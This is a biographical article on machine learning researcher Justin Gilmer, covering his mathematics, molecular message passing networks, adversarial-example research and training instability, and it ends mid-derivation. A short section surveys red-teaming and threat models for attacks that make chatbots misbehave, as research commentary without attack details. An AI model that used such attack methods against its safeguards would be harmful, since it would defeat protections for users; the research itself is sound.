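# Justin Gilmer: from a Rutgers mathematics doctorate to machine learning research at Google Brain

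## From a mathematics doctorate at Rutgers to Google Brain

Justin Gilmer is a machine learning researcher who received his doctorate in mathematics from Rutgers University in 2015 and joined Google the next year. At Google he worked on neural networks that predict the properties of molecules, on images that mislead classifiers, and on why training breaks down. Mathematicians know him for work he did in his spare time. In November 2022 he proved the first constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture, a problem about families of sets that Péter Frankl stated in 1979.

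### Posts and dates

Gilmer wrote his dissertation, *Discrete Local Central Limit Theorems and Boolean Function Complexity Measures*, under Michael Saks, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Justin Gilmer*. As a student he also spent most of a year on the union-closed problem without making progress. When he finished his doctorate, he decided he did not want an academic career and started to teach himself to program, according to Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets*.

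Gilmer entered Google through the Brain Residency, a twelve-month program that placed people new to machine learning research with Google Brain, the company's deep learning team. Google launched the program in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016 (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). Dean and Phillips identify Gilmer as a resident in their list of the residents' papers. Only one class had started when they wrote, so he must have joined in 2016, probably in June. According to Google (2018), the class had 27 people.

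The residency year ended in July 2017. Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, write that many of the residents were staying on the Brain team as full-time employees. They do not name them, but a biographical note from the same year, in Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*, describes Gilmer as a machine learning researcher at Google. He still was one when Quanta Magazine wrote about him after the 2022 proof. In the intervening years he wrote papers with Ian Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini, Ekin Cubuk and Dan Hendrycks on the errors of image classifiers, and collaborated for a long time with George Dahl on training.

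In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team with DeepMind, its London laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. It kept Google Research as a separate organisation. In *Jeffrey Dean*, Dean describes his job as chief scientist as covering both. It is unclear which one Gilmer joined, and where he works in 2026 is unknown. The bibliography *Justin Gilmer* lists at least 40 papers between 2015 and 2024, counting some works twice, once as a preprint and once as published.

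### A game about Boolean functions

Much of Gilmer's doctoral work concerned Boolean functions, which take a string of $n$ bits and return a single bit. One measure of such a function's complexity is its sensitivity, $s(f)$. For each input, count the bits that change the output when flipped alone; $s(f)$ is the largest such count over all inputs. OR, which returns 1 if any bit is 1, has sensitivity $n$ because flipping any bit of the all-zero input changes the output.

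Another measure is the degree. Every Boolean function equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1, and the degree is the number of variables in the longest term. OR on two bits is $x + y - xy$, so its degree is 2. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked in 1989 whether sensitivity can be far smaller than the degree and several related measures. The sensitivity conjecture was that it cannot, and that some fixed power of the sensitivity always bounds the degree. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, calls it one of the "most frustrating and embarrassing open problems" in its field.

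Gilmer, Saks and Michal Koucký of Charles University in Prague approached the conjecture through a game. MaRDI's *J. Gilmer*, a list of his mathematical papers, includes this work under two titles, *A New Approach to the Sensitivity Conjecture* and *A Communication Game Related to the Sensitivity Conjecture*. Alice and Bob play as partners against an adversary and agree on a strategy beforehand. They start with a row of $n$ empty cells. The adversary names the cells one by one, in any order, and Alice must write a 0 or a 1 in each before she hears the next. The adversary chooses the bit for the last cell. Bob then sees the completed row, but not the order in which it was filled, and must output a set of cells that is certain to include the last one. A strategy is measured by the size of the largest set that Bob may have to output.

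Bob can always output all $n$ cells, but with a little planning he can output far fewer. With nine cells, he and Alice divide the row into three blocks of three, and Alice writes 0 everywhere except in the cell that completes a block, where she writes 1. The final cell of the game always completes some block. If the adversary puts a 1 there, each block holds exactly one 1, and Bob outputs the three cells containing 1s. If the adversary puts a 0 there, that block is all zeros, and Bob outputs its three cells. The same plan lets Bob output only $\sqrt{n}$ cells whenever $n$ is a perfect square.

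The open question was whether some strategy costs far less than that, less than every fixed power of $n$. If none does, the sensitivity conjecture follows, and the argument is short enough to give in full:

1. Take a function $f$ of $n$ variables whose degree is $n$, so that the term containing every variable has a nonzero coefficient. Fixing one variable at 0 or at 1 leaves two smaller functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$. The top coefficient of $f$ is the top coefficient of $f_1$ minus that of $f_0$, so at least one of these is nonzero.
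2. Alice can therefore always write a bit that leaves a function of full degree in the remaining cells. When one cell is left, the remaining function has degree 1, which means that its output depends on that cell.
3. Whatever the adversary writes there, flipping that bit in the completed row would change $f$. Bob outputs every cell with this property. He needs at most $s(f)$ cells, and the last one is among them.

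Any function of full degree and low sensitivity thus gives the partners a low-cost strategy. If every strategy costs at least $n^c$ for some fixed $c > 0$, then every function of full degree has sensitivity at least $n^c$. A function of lower degree $d$ reduces to this case, because setting all the variables outside one of its longest terms to 0 leaves a function of $d$ variables with full degree and no greater sensitivity.

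Hao Huang proved the conjecture by another route, in a paper that Epoch AI, a research group, cites as *Annals of Mathematics*, 2019. He showed that any set containing more than half the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube has a corner with at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours inside the set. This gives $\deg(f) \le s(f)^2$ by a previously known equivalence. A result about the game could imply the conjecture, but not the reverse, so Huang's theorem did not determine the game's cost.

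It left open how large the gaps could be. Block sensitivity counts separate groups of bits, at one input, for which flipping the whole group changes the output. It is never smaller than ordinary sensitivity, since a single bit is also a group. Andris Ambainis and Xiaoming Sun had built functions with sensitivity $s$ and block sensitivity $\frac{2}{3}s^2 - \frac{1}{3}s$, a quadratic gap. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of papers written by an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 open problems in the collection. The selection by Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes a superquadratic separation, in which block sensitivity grows faster than the square of sensitivity.

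Specialists had long known that if a single function with sensitivity $s$ had block sensitivity above $c \cdot s^2$, with $c$ greater than 1, repeatedly feeding copies of the function into its own inputs would widen the gap. Gilmer had also studied this operation, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. The "local central limit theorems" in his dissertation title are results in probability. He and Swastik Kopparty proved one for triangles in a random graph, which estimates the chance of seeing exactly $k$ triangles rather than a number within some range.

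### First work on neural networks

With the residency, he moved to a subject with far fewer theorems. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, usually arranged in layers so that the output of one layer is the input of the next. To train a network to predict the energy of a molecule, for example, researchers start with random weights and a set of molecules whose energies are known. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. During training, the weights are repeatedly changed a little in a direction that would reduce the loss, up to millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Since a network can fit its training examples and still do badly on others, researchers set some examples aside and report the test error, which is the share of those that the network gets wrong or, for numerical predictions, the average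 size of its mistakes.

Gilmer's early work at Google still looks like that of a probabilist. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied networks before any training, when the weights are purely random. They followed two different inputs through the layers and calculated how similar the two signals are at each depth $l$. The correlation $c_l$ approaches a limit $c^*$ exponentially:

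$$|c_l - c^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi}$$

The number $\xi$ is a depth, in layers, over which the network preserves information about how the two inputs differ. If the random weights have a small spread, all inputs end up looking alike, and if the spread is large, even nearly identical inputs end up looking unrelated. On the boundary between these regimes, $\xi$ becomes infinite and a signal can pass through a network of any depth.

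The authors guessed that a network can be trained only if information can get through it, and tested this on two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10. Networks trained successfully when their depth was not much larger than $\xi$, as a formula worked out beforehand for random networks had predicted. The calculation also showed that even a little dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, removes the boundary and so rules out training at unlimited depth. These results were for plain, fully connected networks, and practical designs are more complicated.

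### Neural message passing

Gilmer's best-known paper from the residency year is *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), written with Schoenholz, Patrick Riley, Oriol Vinyals and George Dahl. Quantum mechanics determines a molecule's properties, but the equations are too hard to solve exactly, so chemists use approximations. The most common, density functional theory (DFT), takes about an hour on one processor core for a molecule with nine atoms heavier than hydrogen, and the time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Gilmer and his colleagues estimated that a neural network trained on finished DFT calculations could reproduce their results about 300,000 times faster.

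A molecule's atoms have no natural order, so a neural network that reads them as a list may give a different answer when the order changes. A network can avoid this by treating the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and using only operations that don't depend on how the atoms are numbered. At least eight earlier models took roughly this approach, each with its own notation. Gilmer and colleagues wrote them all in one form, which they named the message passing neural network.

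Each atom $v$ has a state $h_v$, a list of numbers that starts out as a description of the atom. Each edge has features $e_{vw}$, such as the type of bond. In every round an atom first adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})$$

It then updates its state, by a rule $U$ that, like $M$, may change from round to round:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

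After $T$ rounds a readout function turns the set of all final states into a prediction for the whole molecule:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^{\text{final}} : v \in G\})$$

Training adjusts the weights in $M$, $U$ and $R$ together. The sum over neighbours does not depend on their order, and the readout must not depend on the order of the atoms, so the numbering of the atoms does not affect the result.

Suppose each atom in a water molecule has a single number as its state, starting at its atomic number, with 8 for oxygen and 1 for each hydrogen. In each round, every atom receives a message from each atom it is bonded to, equal to half that neighbour's state, and adds the messages to its own state. (A real model would learn these rules in training.) The oxygen receives 0.5 from each hydrogen and moves from 8 to 9, while each hydrogen receives 4 from the oxygen and moves from 1 to 5. If the readout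 is a plain sum, the prediction after one round is 9 + 5 + 5 = 19, and swapping the two hydrogens doesn't change it.

So far neither hydrogen's state reflects the other hydrogen. In the second round the oxygen passes on half of 9, which already includes a contribution from each hydrogen, and each hydrogen's state becomes 9.5. Because information travels one bond per round, the number of rounds matters, and several of the paper's experiments add shortcuts for distant atoms.

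Comparing the older models also exposed weaknesses in them. In a 2015 design by David Duvenaud and colleagues, each message consists of the neighbour's state placed next to the bond's features. Summing an atom's messages gives one total for the neighbours and a separate total for the bonds, which don't show which neighbour was at the end of which bond. The best design that Gilmer and his co-authors found uses a small network to turn the features of each edge into a matrix, and multiplies the neighbour's state by that matrix. They also tried messages that depend on the states of both atoms, which did much worse even though they should be more expressive.

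Gilmer and his coauthors tested their networks on QM9, a public collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, with at most nine heavy atoms each. It gives 13 properties for each molecule, all computed with DFT, including the energy needed to pull the molecule apart and the frequency of its fastest vibration. They used 10,000 molecules to choose between models, 10,000 for the final test, and the remaining 110,000 or so for training. They trained every network for three million steps, with a learning rate that started between 0.00001 and 0.0005 and then decreased. For each property, they tried 50 random combinations of settings.

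Chemists have a target error for each property, known as chemical accuracy. The network met it on 11 of the 13 properties, though one only narrowly, with an error of 0.99 times the target. It missed on the gap between two electron energy levels, at 1.6 times the target, and on the vibrational energy that remains at absolute zero, at 1.27 times. Averaged over all the properties, its error was 0.68 of the target, compared with 1.35 for the best of the hand-designed descriptions of molecules. Those baselines were strong, as they came from a companion study with the University of Basel that had first compared a wide range of existing methods on the same data, according to Google's *Predicting Properties of Molecules with Machine Learning* (2017).

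It is less clear how useful this was to working chemists. The network's accuracy was measured against DFT, which has errors of its own. The best network also needs the positions of the atoms, which in QM9 come from a DFT calculation, so for a new molecule somebody would have to find them another way. Without positions, the best variant reached chemical accuracy on only 5 properties, and it still used the partial charge on each atom, a DFT output that the authors acknowledged would not be available in practice. They also left open whether the method would work on molecules larger than those in the training set, and suspected that this would be hard.

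The paper's way of organising the subject has lasted better than its scores. Meta's UMA, a 2025 model of molecules and materials, still passes messages between neighbouring atoms, but its states rotate along with the molecule, and it predicts the forces on atoms as well as energies. Boltz-2, a 2025 model that predicts how proteins and small molecules bind, departs further from the paper's approach. It relies mostly on attention, which learns how much weight to give each piece of incoming information. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested trying attention on the messages in 2017.

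## Adversarial examples and robustness to degraded images

After his residency year, Gilmer moved from molecules to image classifiers, networks that give each picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Over the next three years, he and a changing group of co-authors studied how these networks fail. They came to think that the field focused too much on one peculiar kind of failure and too little on the ordinary problem that classifiers do badly on images that differ somewhat from their training data.

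### The small-perturbation setting

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this failure in a 2014 conference paper, in which they made tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, coined the name "adversarial example". Goodfellow (2018) preferred a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake, whether or not the change is small.

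Most research kept to small changes all the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In the standard setting, the attacker receives a random test image $x$ and may add a change $\delta$ of limited size:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The value of $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change to an image. With $p = 2$, size is ordinary straight-line distance, and with $p = \infty$, no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A model's robustness is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error.

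Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by running an attack and counting how often it fails. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed in a series of papers that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. One method that held up better was adversarial training, in which the network trains on the worst altered images an attack can find.

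### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for a geometric cause of adversarial examples, whereas most explanations involved some flaw in the design or training of networks. They replaced photographs with data they could describe exactly. Each example was a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had to tell which sphere a point was on.

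They trained an ordinary network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving only along that point's own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

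To see why, we can pick any direction and call it north. The height of a random point on the inner sphere is then roughly a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator. If the network's errors form a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere, the cap must begin at a height of about 0.10, because a normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. A typical point, near the equator, is only about that far from an error. If the error rate is a million times lower, so that the cap covers one hundred-millionth of the sphere, the cap still begins at a height of 0.25, only about two and a half times as far away.

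A cap is also the best case. By a known theorem, no other region of the same size is further, on average, from the points of the sphere. If $p$ is the accuracy on the inner sphere, $E$ the set of errors and $d(E)$ the average distance to the nearest one, then for every possible model

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The authors trained 60 networks of three designs, and in all of them the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. On these data, then, the only way to push errors away is to make far fewer of them.

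One of the three designs has an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients as its boundary, and it makes no errors only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, so the model must get some points wrong. Yet it made no errors in 20 million random tests, because on a typical point the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small.

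An obvious objection is that the data are synthetic, and a sphere looks the same in every direction while a collection of photographs does not. Gilmer and his co-authors tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them, while a real network with 0.7% test error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not force errors to be that close on MNIST. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, credit the spheres paper with starting a line of such theorems, but thought it unclear whether they apply to real images and devised a way to estimate this from data. The spheres show that adversarial examples can arise without any defect peculiar to neural networks, but they are only an analogy for photographs.

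### What real attackers do

In July 2018 Gilmer published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a long critique of the field, with Ryan Adams of Princeton and three Google colleagues, Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl. They found the same small-perturbation rules in well over fifty papers on defences. Many of those papers cited security as a motivation, so the group asked which real attackers would have to follow such rules.

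Their answer began with a classification of threat models, which are statements of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. An attacker may want any error at all or one specific error. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model and its training data down to a limited number of queries. It also matters who moves first, since the owner of a spam filter can retrain it after each new trick, while the standard rules demand a model that withstands every future attack. The authors divided permitted actions into five kinds:

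| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that people would not find suspicious | A disguise that gets past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam, malware |
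| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The standard rules come closest to the top row, the only one without a convincing example. Papers often described a hypothetical attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Such an attacker could knock the sign over instead, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The mathematical limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see but usually changes the pixel values a great deal.

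Attackers can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raised the error rate on ordinary test images, which made this simple attack more likely to work. As a demonstration, the authors altered only the background of MNIST digits, leaving each digit legible, and the network with the strongest known defence failed every time. When they instead drew a line at random across the image, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

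Gilmer and his co-authors asked that any paper claiming a security benefit start from a real system and the ways people attack it, and explain why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. They praised an earlier spam filter that D. Sculley and colleagues had designed to counter deliberate misspelling, a common trick at the time. To measure progress, they suggested leaving whole families of image changes out of training and then testing on them. They added that the best defence may lie outside the classifier, as when a voice assistant notifies its owner of every command it receives. Researchers with no such threat in mind could still study small perturbations as a machine learning problem.

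Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in a passage under his own name. He argued that, for security, the volume of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that researchers should weigh performance with and without an attacker by how often they expect one. In his example, one defence was worth the loss in ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

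He also co-wrote the best-known defence of the standard rules, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In it, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agreed that the small-perturbation limit does not match real threats well. They still considered work on it useful, because the limit is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claimed defence, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. They also gave a reason that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it.

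This is persuasive about defences that fail the small-perturbation test, but passing the test does not show that a defence is robust to other changes. The MNIST defence passed and was useless against a changed background. The limit on perturbation size therefore makes sense as a first test, but the complaint about security claims still holds.

A blog post with the same title as the critique, *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, raises a more awkward problem for the alternative. Specifying exactly which changes preserve an image's content requires knowing how people perceive it, which may be as hard as building the ideal classifier. Gilmer and colleagues had seen a version of this problem, since some of the best available measures of image similarity were themselves neural networks. Their held-out image changes were a way around it.

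### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked adversarial examples to errors on images that contain random noise. Their argument begins with a linear model, for which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. They take an image that the model labels correctly, at distance $d$ from the boundary, and add an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ values. The share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is $\mu$.

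1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. It is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is.
2. The model errs when that number exceeds $d$. This happens with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.
3. Solving for the distance gives $d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$.

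With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. The noisy copies are typically at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for an image of 3,072 values. A model that fails on 1% of these random changes must therefore have an error more than 20 times closer.

Neural networks are not linear, but for most test images the measured distances were close to the formula's prediction. For example, when noise at $\sigma = 0.08$ was added to a panda photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide for a single picture. For any model, however, at least half of the noisy copies themselves are guaranteed to lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$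 of an error.

If adversarial robustness and corruption robustness are so closely linked, researchers can learn about the first, which is harder to measure, by measuring the second. Corruption robustness is a model's accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, fog and the like, with no attacker involved, and anyone can measure it by counting mistakes. Ford and his co-authors tested a group of defences that others had already discredited and found that none improved accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test would have given an earlier warning that they were flawed.

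The link has exceptions. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

That year Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot make sense of and small changes can destroy. Training rewards networks for using these "non-robust features". The group built training sets in which only such features were informative, and networks trained on them still classified ordinary images well.

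Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks replied in a published comment that the hypothesis was a special case of something researchers who study changing data already accepted, that models rely on superficial correlations which may not hold after deployment. They cited networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only fine detail in images that look plain grey to a person. They argued that adversarial examples should be expected from models that fail in noise, and that the field should stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and build harder, more varied tests. The MIT group agreed that small perturbations are only a small part of the changes that models should withstand. It added that most researchers had treated failures in noise as a bug that better models would remove, whereas non-robust features might explain those failures too.

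The two accounts are compatible. The noise formula relates the distance to the nearest error to the error rate, but does not explain why networks make so many errors in noise. Reliance on fragile features is one possible reason. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputed whether those features are truly useful or only appear so in the kind of model from which researchers extract them.

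### Training for unforeseen damage

Gilmer also worked on making classifiers more robust. Training on blurred images, for instance, tends to help only with that particular kind of blur. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, a paper that Gilmer co-wrote with Ekin Cubuk and others, tried to avoid this with random variety. For each training image $x$, their program makes three altered versions $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$, each by applying one to three random operations such as a rotation or a shift. It blends them with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and then blends the result with the original:

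$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

If $m$ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final picture is half original, with the altered versions contributing 25%, 15% and 10%. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations soon ruins it.

The second ingredient is an extra term in the loss. The program makes two blended copies of each image, and the network outputs a set of label probabilities for the original and for each copy. Call these $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and their average $M$. The extra term is a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

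$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero when all three agree, so training pushes the network towards giving the same answer for every version.

The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Training excluded any operation that overlapped with those 15. Scores measure error relative to AlexNet, a 2012 network whose score is set at 100%. AugMix reduced a standard network's score from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on undamaged images from 23.9% to 22.4%. A similar test on CIFAR-10 images measured the effect of each part of the method. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with random chains of operations alone, 13.1% with blending, and 11.2% with blending and the consistency term.

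In a follow-up, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo, Gilmer and colleagues combined AugMix with a newer technique and reduced the error on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 53.2%. But networks trained on North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the methods they tried helped much.

ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that recent models' scores on tests from its generation are levelling off near the top. Models now train on huge collections of web images that already contain blur and compression damage, so a good score may only reflect familiarity with such damage. The replacement test, LAION-C, uses six new kinds of distortion.

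### Threat models for language models

Much of the research on attacks now concerns language models, and researchers have moved away from the old limit without agreeing on a replacement. Someone trying to make a chatbot misbehave can type anything, which puts many attacks in the bottom row of the 2018 table. *Position* (2025), a paper on the field's lack of progress, argues that the new problems are less clearly defined than the old ones and harder to solve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure, and even the toy problem of robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved.

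One difficulty, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, is that some robustness tests count copyright compliance as a security property. Many also use a company's own model as the judge, and the company may change it. Some of the more efficient automatic attacks need full access to a model's internals, so they are mostly useful to developers and are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

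For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), fifteen researchers checked papers on the security of language models for nine common methodological mistakes and found at least one in every paper. The mistakes include leaked test data and the use of unstable commercial models, so the result concerns general rigour more than threat models. The gap between research and practice that Gilmer and his co-authors complained of also remains. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports user studies meant to help bridge the gap between academic research on these attacks and what companies do about them.

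## Why the training of neural networks becomes unstable

By 2021 Gilmer had turned from studying the errors of trained networks to how training goes wrong. A training run can diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and the network stops learning. A lower learning rate usually prevents this but slows training. George Dahl, a co-author of the 2017 molecule paper, worked with him on two studies of why high learning rates fail and on a public benchmark for training methods.

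### Curvature and the size of a step

The simplest case is a network with one weight $x$ and the loss $f(x) = \lambda x^2/2$. The number $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope at $x$ is $\lambda x$, and gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the slope:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

Every step multiplies $x$ by the same factor, so $x$ approaches the minimum at 0 only if that factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive $\lambda$, this means

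$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. If $\lambda = 15$, the factor is −0.5, and a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. It overshoots the minimum every time but gets closer. If $\lambda = 25$, the factor is −1.5, and the weight moves to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375. After ten steps it is almost 58 away from the minimum.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Near any point the loss is roughly quadratic, with a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, in place of $\lambda$. Along each eigenvector of this matrix, gradient descent behaves as in the one-weight example, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate for the whole network, because one unstable direction is enough to make the loss grow. If the sharpness is 25, the learning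 rate must stay below 0.08, so along a direction with a curvature of 0.1, each step covers less than 0.8% of the remaining distance to the minimum.

On an exactly quadratic loss, any run above the limit diverges, but real networks can often train above it without diverging. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there for most of training. They named this regime the edge of stability.

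Adding a second weight $y$ that affects the curvature shows how training can recover when the curvature is above $2/\eta$. Let the loss be $\lambda(y)\,x^2/2$. Its slope in the $y$ direction is $\lambda'(y)\,x^2/2$, which grows with the square of the swings in $x$. Large swings therefore push $y$ towards lower curvature, and they shrink once $\lambda(y)$ is below $2/\eta$.

### Warmup, initialization and normalization

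In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) asked what limits the learning rate in more ordinary training, where each step uses a small batch of examples. They trained the image classifiers WideResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also trained transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, to predict text and to translate from English to German. They varied the learning rate and the usual stabilising techniques, and measured the sharpness during training.

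Runs succeeded only if they reached a region where the sharpness was at or below about $2/\eta$. Those that diverged had been above this limit shortly before. Sharpness before training predicted the outcome less reliably. Some networks started above the limit and were briefly unstable before reaching a flatter region, while others started below it and diverged anyway because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. Researchers who judge a new design only by its state before training can therefore be misled.

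Warmup is a common technique that raises the learning rate gradually from zero to its peak. In one experiment with a WideResNet, the learning rate rose to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so the limit on sharpness fell from 200 at step 100 to 40 at step 500 and 20 at the end. Whenever the learning rate slightly exceeds what the current sharpness allows, the resulting swings push the weights towards a flatter region. The measured sharpness followed the limit down and the network trained successfully, whereas without warmup it diverged within three steps.

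Better starting weights have a similar effect. MetaInit, a method that adjusts the random weights before training so that the loss curves less, let the same network train at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup. The sharpness still climbed to around $2/\eta$, so MetaInit helped by getting the network through the start of training. Making the default starting weights 1.5 times as large caused the network to diverge at learning rates above 0.01.

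Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch, had a less simple effect. It lowered the sharpness of the WideResNet early in training, but DenseNets started out sharper with it than without it, and some diverged at lower learning rates. With warmup added, the normalized DenseNets could train at rates above 0.1, where those without normalization failed with or without warmup. This counts against the common view that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother from the start.

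If these techniques all work by reducing sharpness, plain warmup should replace some of the more elaborate ones. ResNet-50 without normalization reached 76.2% accuracy with warmup and a cap on gradient size, compared with 76.0% to 76.2% for three specialised initialization methods. Gilmer and his co-authors took the competing figures from the original papers, so other details of training may have differed. Warmup alone was not enough for a transformer without normalization, whose first gradients had a size of around $10^{20}$, so Gilmer and his co-authors also divided its starting weights by four.

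Sharpness also affects how much a researcher gains from more hardware. Larger batches spread the work over more chips, but they save many training steps only if the learning rate can rise too. Training sped up almost in proportion to the batch size for the WideResNet with low sharpness. For the WideResNet with enlarged starting weights, the best learning rate stayed near 0.003, and larger batches barely helped.

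### Adam at its own threshold

Many researchers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam gives each weight its own step size by dividing the learning rate by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Gilmer and colleagues found that transformers trained with Adam became unstable when a suitably adjusted sharpness crossed about $40/\eta$. They fitted the 40 to their measurements and could not derive it.

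*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) showed that the number should be 38. Cohen did this work as a student researcher at Google, and Gilmer was the last author. The paper appeared four months before Gilmer's union-closed proof.

If Adam divides the learning rate for a single weight by $p$, each plain step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta\lambda/p$, so $\lambda/p$ replaces $\lambda$. For a whole network, the divisors form a diagonal matrix $P$, called the preconditioner. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1}H$, where $H$ is the Hessian.

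The 38 comes from momentum. Adam does not follow the latest gradient $g$ but a running average $m$, with $\beta$ usually set to 0.9:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g$$

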